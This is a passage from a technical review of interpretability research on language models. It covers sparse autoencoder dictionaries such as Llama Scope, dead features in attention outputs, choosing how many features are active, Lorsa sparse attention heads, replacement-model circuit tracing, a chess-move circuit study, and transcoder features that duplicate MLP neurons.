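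They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma Scope, it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. A wider dictionary can therefore gain a Brexit feature while its general feature for historical movements stops activating on Brexit. The GPT-4o scores could not show these missing activations because they cover only texts on which a feature is active.

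Features that recur in different models are less likely to be accidents of training. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024), which He co-authored, compared Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size, which has no attention layers. The study matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most closely. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythia models trained from different random seeds and 0.81 for two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed, though the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to individual tokens. He also co-authored *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), on how features form during training.

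### Dead features in attention outputs

Zhengfu He and colleagues wrote in 2024 that dead features were "rarely an issue" in their SAEs, and they left out the extra loss term that other teams use to revive dead features. The activation frequencies they plotted all came from residual-stream dictionaries. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) later examined the whole suite and found that, in every layer, the dictionaries for attention outputs had far more dead features than most of the others. Zhengfu He is the fourth of that paper's five authors, and according to its contribution statement, he and Junxuan Wang jointly discovered the pattern.

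The study links dead features to effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of activations really uses. To compute it, researchers measure the spread of the activations along perpendicular directions and divide each value by the total to get shares p_k. The effective rank is then

exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

The effective rank is 2 if two directions have equal shares, and about 1.4 if their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Attention outputs have an effective rank of around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern also appears in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

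The team trained further SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B to check the link. With 32,768 features, these shares were dead, meaning that they never activated over 10 million tokens:

| Activations | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
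| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs are much worse throughout, but effective rank can't fully explain why features die. In the residual stream at an L0 of 32, 46% of features are dead in layer 15 and 0.3% in layer 23, although the two layers have almost the same effective rank.

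A plausible mechanism is that randomly chosen starting directions lie partly in dimensions that attention outputs hardly use. A feature that starts this way responds weakly and may never reach the top 50, in which case it gets no training signal from the reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues therefore find the 768 directions along which the activations vary most, project the random starting directions onto the space these span, and then train as usual.

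For the attention output of layer 15, with 32,768 features and K = 50, the new initialisation lowered the number of dead features from 16,144 to 4 and the normalised reconstruction error from 0.334 to 0.317. The extra loss term that Llama Scope had omitted also worked well, leaving 55 dead features and an error of 0.322. In layer 7, the new initialisation left 5,308 dead features, against 98 with the extra loss term, but it again had the lower error. Some of the features that the loss term revives seem to contribute little to reconstruction.

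With about a million features, the share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1%, but this also required a different optimiser, SparseAdam. Standard optimisers adjust weights using a running average of past updates, called momentum. If a feature has long been inactive, its momentum is out of date and can cause a damaging jump when the feature activates again. SparseAdam updates momentum only for active features.

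These experiments give some causal evidence, since changing only the starting directions revived most features in layer 15, while starting in a random subspace made the results worse. Wang and colleagues still regard the mechanism as unresolved. Their method also fails when combined with K-annealing. In related experiments, they saw features drift out of the useful subspace when L0 stayed high for a long time early in training. So fixing Llama Scope's attention dictionaries would require changing the annealing schedule as well as adding the new initialisation.

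### How many features should be active?

He and colleagues treat the drop in L0 from 150 to 50 as an improvement because reconstruction was at least as good. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that this kind of comparison can be misleading. If an SAE is limited to fewer active features than the model has, it can reduce its error by mixing features that occur together.

Suppose two concepts, A and B, have directions at right angles. A occurs alone 40% of the time, both occur together 40% of the time, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. The SAE may use only one feature per token. If that feature points exactly along A, the squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.4. If the feature tilts towards B, with components along A and B in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, the errors in those two cases are 0.31 and 0.08, for an average of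 0.15. Because the tilted feature gives a lower error, training will move the feature away from A's true direction.

The same happened in a larger simulation with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 5, a trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with all the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that includes a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

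In real models the right L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the decoder directions overlap, since mixing features makes these directions more alike. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of SAE features also performed best at an L0 of around 200 on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

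If the result carries over to Llama-3.1-8B, K = 50 is too low and many Llama Scope features are mixtures. The fixed threshold wouldn't help, because the SAE learned its directions while it was limited to 50 active features. K-annealing seems harmless, since in simulations, SAEs that started with too high an L0 and came down to the right value still learned the correct features, while those that started too low didn't fully recover. A higher K would also reduce dead features, as the table above shows.

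But the case against an L0 of 50 is not conclusive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test Llama-3.1-8B or standard TopK, though they expect their results to apply to the latter. Their overlap measure is better at ruling out values clearly too low than at finding the best one. In the earlier absorption study, also led by Chanin, Gemma Scope's features for first letters were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warned against deriving an optimal L0 from this because the results varied by letter. Either set of results makes it hard to justify using a single L0 for every layer and both widths, as Llama Scope does.

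Newer suites use similar values of K. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen models, uses 50 or 100. It covers only the residual stream, according to a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), so Llama Scope remains more useful for studying what attention and MLP layers each contribute.

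## Replacing attention with sparse heads

Llama Scope's attention dictionaries describe what an attention layer writes to the residual stream, but not why the layer attended to one earlier token rather than another. Researchers usually investigate this by examining attention heads one at a time, which can mislead them if several heads jointly perform one function.

Suppose two heads read the same direction and write the same direction. The first gives half its attention to "Harry" and half to "London". The second attends only to "London" and copies at half strength with the opposite sign. Their contributions from "London" cancel, so together the heads copy only from "Harry". Anyone who examined them separately would conclude that both copy from "London".

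In their 2025 attention paper, He and colleagues hypothesise that attention superposition is common, meaning that one unit of attention behaviour can involve several heads and one head can serve several units. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also complete acronyms and copy tokens. An earlier attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them. SAE features can also depend on several heads, as one feature in Othello-GPT depended on two. Most of this evidence is indirect, since a head could be hard to interpret for other reasons.

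### How Lorsa works

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) does for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP. It takes in the same residual-stream vectors as the original layer and learns to predict that layer's output, with the squared error as its only loss. It has three steps:

1. Each head h computes attention weights A_h(i, j) from queries and keys, as an ordinary head does.
2. Each head reads a single number from every token up to position i and adds these numbers up, weighted by attention: z_h(i) = Σ_j A_h(i, j) (w_V · x_j).
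3. At each position, only the K heads with the largest z count. Each of them writes z_h(i) times its own output direction w_O, and the sum of these writes is the layer's output.

An ordinary head in Llama-3.1-8B moves 128 numbers from one token to another, while a Lorsa head moves one. Its activation z is therefore similar to the activation of an SAE feature. Each term of the sum in step 2 is one earlier token's contribution to z, and Zhengfu He and colleagues call these terms the z pattern.

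In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhengfu He and colleagues replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active per token. If every head had its own QK circuit of the usual size, a single layer would need over 30 billion parameters, about four times as many as the whole model. Groups of 128 heads therefore share QK weights, which leaves 256 independent QK circuits per layer. Each head needs about 4,000 parameters for the direction it reads, 4,000 for the direction it writes and 8,000 for its share of the QK weights. The total is about 512 million parameters per layer, compared with 64 million in the original.

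Ideally, the QK circuits would be one-dimensional too. But prediction became much worse when He and colleagues gave them fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, or used fewer independent QK circuits than the original layer has heads. They suggest that some attention units need many QK dimensions. An induction head, for example, has to recognise a repeat of any token, so it needs to compare many "previous token is X" features.

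Because of the sharing, a group of Lorsa heads closely resembles one ordinary head in which only some output directions are active at a time. He and colleagues tested whether Lorsa merely copies the original QK circuits. Lorsa left 11.2% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when they started from the original QK weights and let training change them, and 12.4% when they kept those weights fixed. They conclude that Lorsa learns something about where to attend that the original weights don't capture. But fixing the weights forces each Lorsa head to attend in the same way as one of the original heads, and Lorsa still predicts the output almost as well.

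### How many units span several heads?

He and colleagues expressed the output of every Lorsa head in Pythia-160M as a combination of the original heads' outputs, then counted the fewest original heads that together supply more than 90% of it. According to the paper's main text, about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread across several original heads, but the appendix puts the share at about half. In its breakdown, about half of the Lorsa heads come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The 25% may refer to Lorsa heads that need at least three original heads.

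One of the units that span two heads is an induction unit for the word "you", which draws almost equally on heads 0 and 7 of layer 5. In a general test of induction, head 0 had more than six times the effect of head 7, so a researcher ranking individual heads might have dismissed head 7 as minor.

Both estimates count units in a trained dictionary, and training might combine behaviours that the model keeps separate, as SAEs do when their L0 is too low. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe a more direct test, which Anthropic ran in 2025 on an 18-layer model. They trained multitoken transcoders, in which each feature reads one direction from earlier tokens and moves it using a weighted mix of the model's own attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head's pattern, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the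 same error. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

This is better evidence for attention superposition, although Jermyn and colleagues call it only a moderate update and all their results preliminary. It also suggests a larger penalty than Lorsa's test with fixed QK weights. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one measures extra features at equal error and the other measures extra error.

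### How Llama fetches 36 and 62

Arithmetic provides the clearest example of what Lorsa can reveal. Given "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B has to bring both numbers to the position of the equals sign. He and colleagues found six Lorsa heads that do this, three for each number, and worked out what each head responds to by plotting its activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

| Number | First head | Second head | Third head |
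|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 27 to 43 | last digit 4, 5 or 6 | last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 38 to 63 | 55 to 99 | last digit 2 |

For the first number, the two conditions on the last digit leave only 6, and the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6 is 36. For the second, the two ranges overlap from 55 to 63, and only 62 ends in 2. Each set of three heads identifies its number exactly, though no single head represents it. Earlier work on neurons had also described arithmetic in language models as a collection of unrelated rules of thumb.

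He and colleagues found the heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a head's removal affect the output only through the MLPs and the residual stream. This shows that the heads influence the answer, but it doesn't show that later layers combine the three signals in this way. The labels also depend on the operation. The "last digit 2" head responds in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, and in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12.

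Lorsa also recovered finer-grained versions of known heads, such as separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Some Llama heads attend from every later token in a passage to words on one topic, such as the presidency. He and colleagues hypothesize that these heads keep the model's predictions on topic. The paper's ICLR 2026 version adds "subtoken induction heads", which work with characters rather than whole tokens.

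### Interpretability and limits

To compare Lorsa with SAEs, He and colleagues trained both at the same size on Pythia-160M. GPT-4o read 8 contexts in which a head or feature was most active and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict activity in 4 more high-activity contexts and 4 random ones. The team ran 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, each with 100 heads and 100 features, covering both activations and the earlier tokens that contributed to them. Lorsa scored higher in 6, SAEs in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. The comparisons showed no sign that Lorsa heads are harder to interpret than SAE features, but they used a small model, not Llama.

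The shared QK circuits are a more serious limitation. If 128 heads share the same attention scores, a researcher may not be able to understand each head independently. He and colleagues find that the heads in some groups have related meanings, while those in other groups have no obvious connection.

Most Lorsa heads are also inactive, a problem they share with the features of attention SAEs. Wang and colleagues later reduced this sharply and improved reconstruction by matching each group of Lorsa heads to one original head. They initialised each group with that head's QK weights and with the directions the head actually uses. This method could favour units that belong to a single original head, so the estimate of how many units span several heads would have to be repeated for dictionaries trained this way.

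Lorsa and SAEs do badly on the same layers and tokens, and when they are trained on the same layer, their errors tend to point in similar directions. Zhengfu He and colleagues suspect that both methods miss the same things, such as very rare features or parts of the computation that are non-linear or not sparse. If so, agreement between an SAE and Lorsa is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Lorsa also treats each layer separately, so it can't capture a unit spread across several layers. Jermyn and colleagues found signs that such units exist. They trained one SAE on the value vectors (the information that heads read from each token) of two layers together, and separate SAEs on each layer alone. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features for the same error. Heads can also work together across layers. For example, the output of earlier heads helps determine where an ordinary induction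 head attends. Zhengfu He's team looked for Lorsa heads that interact in this way, but their early attempts failed.

### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic had tried something close to Lorsa before they turned to multitoken transcoders. Their attention replacement layer also had many heads and learned to imitate the original layer. Lorsa fixes the size of each head's QK and OV circuits in advance, while Anthropic's version let the size vary between heads, with a penalty that favoured small circuits. A head that responds to one fixed pair of tokens could then be one-dimensional, while an induction head that copies many kinds of information could remain a single head with many dimensions.

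The team found some interpretable heads, including ones that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The layer was hard to scale to many heads, and the team had many settings to choose without a clear measure of which choices were better. They concluded that the approach could probably work but would not be easy, and moved on to smaller experiments.

Lorsa avoids much of this difficulty by giving each head one output dimension and fixing the number of active heads, but it assumes that attention units are one-dimensional. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the features of their multitoken transcoders by which attention heads they use. Group sizes varied smoothly, whereas two distinct kinds of unit, narrow and broad, should have produced many small groups and a few large ones. This suggests that attention units have no standard number of dimensions, so Lorsa's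 separate induction heads for names and abbreviations might be parts of one broader mechanism.

### Complete replacement models

In February 2026, OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models, which replace the MLP layers with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa, aiming to trace a whole circuit through interpretable parts. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) had replaced only the MLPs and kept the attention patterns from the original model's run. Its graphs could show that information had moved from one token to another, but not why the model had attended to the first token.

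In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring trained dictionaries, could now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The release is called Llama Scope 2 on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page, although Qwen is not a Llama model. The label of the first layer's Lorsa dictionary suggests that it has about 16,000 heads, with 64 active per token.

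In these graphs, Lorsa heads appear as nodes alongside transcoder features. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each Lorsa node comes with a list of the features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs with one feature from each position. As with the method in the Othello paper, the list explains individual attention scores but not their relative strength. Kamath and colleagues had added a similar analysis to Anthropic's graphs in July 2025, but kept the model's original heads.

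Replacing attention as well as the MLPs adds a second approximation to every layer. Some researchers avoid this by working with the original model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method for identifying the signals behind each head's attention in a single run, without replacement layers or patching.

Researchers could also train the model's own attention to be sparse, for example by penalising it for attending to many tokens at once. They would then not have to rely on a copy that might be inaccurate, but the extra training could change the mechanisms they wanted to study. OpenAI took a related approach by training a small model on Python code while keeping most of its weights at zero. The public tool for inspecting that model covers only the MLPs so far.

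### Tracing a chess move

The most detailed use of transcoders and Lorsa together is the 2026 chess study, which He co-authored. Lin and colleagues trained both on Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that represents each of the board's 64 squares as a token and plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. Unlike the Othello paper, the study relies on interventions. The team removed one feature at a time from the original model's residual stream and measured how the probability of a move changed. They kept the most influential features and connected them by measuring how removing one changed the activation of the others.

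In the main example, White can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The model gives this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture. The checkmate works because a white bishop on d3 also controls h7. Three Lorsa heads, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking their attention to d3 lowered the probability of checkmate from 28.8% to 23.4%, so other features probably carry the same information. Subtracting twice each head's output lowered the probability to 0.7%, but that does more than remove the heads' contribution and may push the model into an unnatural state.

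Lin and colleagues also tried to explain why the model hesitates. When they removed the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of checkmate rose to 90.6%. Taking the pawn itself off the board raised it to 91.7%, which is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn. They have less support for their further claim that the model gives too much weight to defence. Removing the pawn feature weakened a queen-exchange feature by 37%, but strongly suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points. Most of the roughly 62-point increase from removing the pawn feature must therefore have another cause.

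Across many positions, the team compared the 100 most influential features for each of the model's two preferred moves. On average, 7% of all the features on the two lists appeared on both. This overlap was 1.6% when the model clearly preferred one move and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates moves largely in parallel. They studied only one model, and language models could not reliably interpret its features, so people still have to do much of the interpretation.

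### Transcoder features that are really neurons

A recent finding raises doubts about what the transcoders in such models add. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are nearly copies of individual MLP neurons. Such a feature's encoder row and decoder column each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output directions of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They are much rarer in early layers.

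Neuron features are also more stable across training runs. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and about half of these were not neuron features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's claim that only neuron features recur is too strong.

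They also built a replacement for the MLP from its own most active neurons, with a small trained correction. It reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to matter little for the model's behaviour.

Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while neurons almost never were. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but harder at lower ones. The chess players' ratings strongly favoured transcoder features over neurons, which suggests that the benefit depends on the model.

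If the finding carries over to Llama Scope 2, many late-layer transcoder nodes in its graphs are neurons that researchers could have studied without training a transcoder. Many of the other features might not reappear if OpenMOSS retrained the transcoders. That would make those features a poor basis for the "common language" that the first Llama Scope was meant to provide.

The result does not transfer directly to Lorsa, because an attention head has nothing equivalent to neurons. Its value and output matrices can be rewritten in infinitely many ways without changing what the head does, so none of its 128 internal dimensions is special. A similar test would be to train Lorsa twice from different random starting points and count how many heads appear both times.
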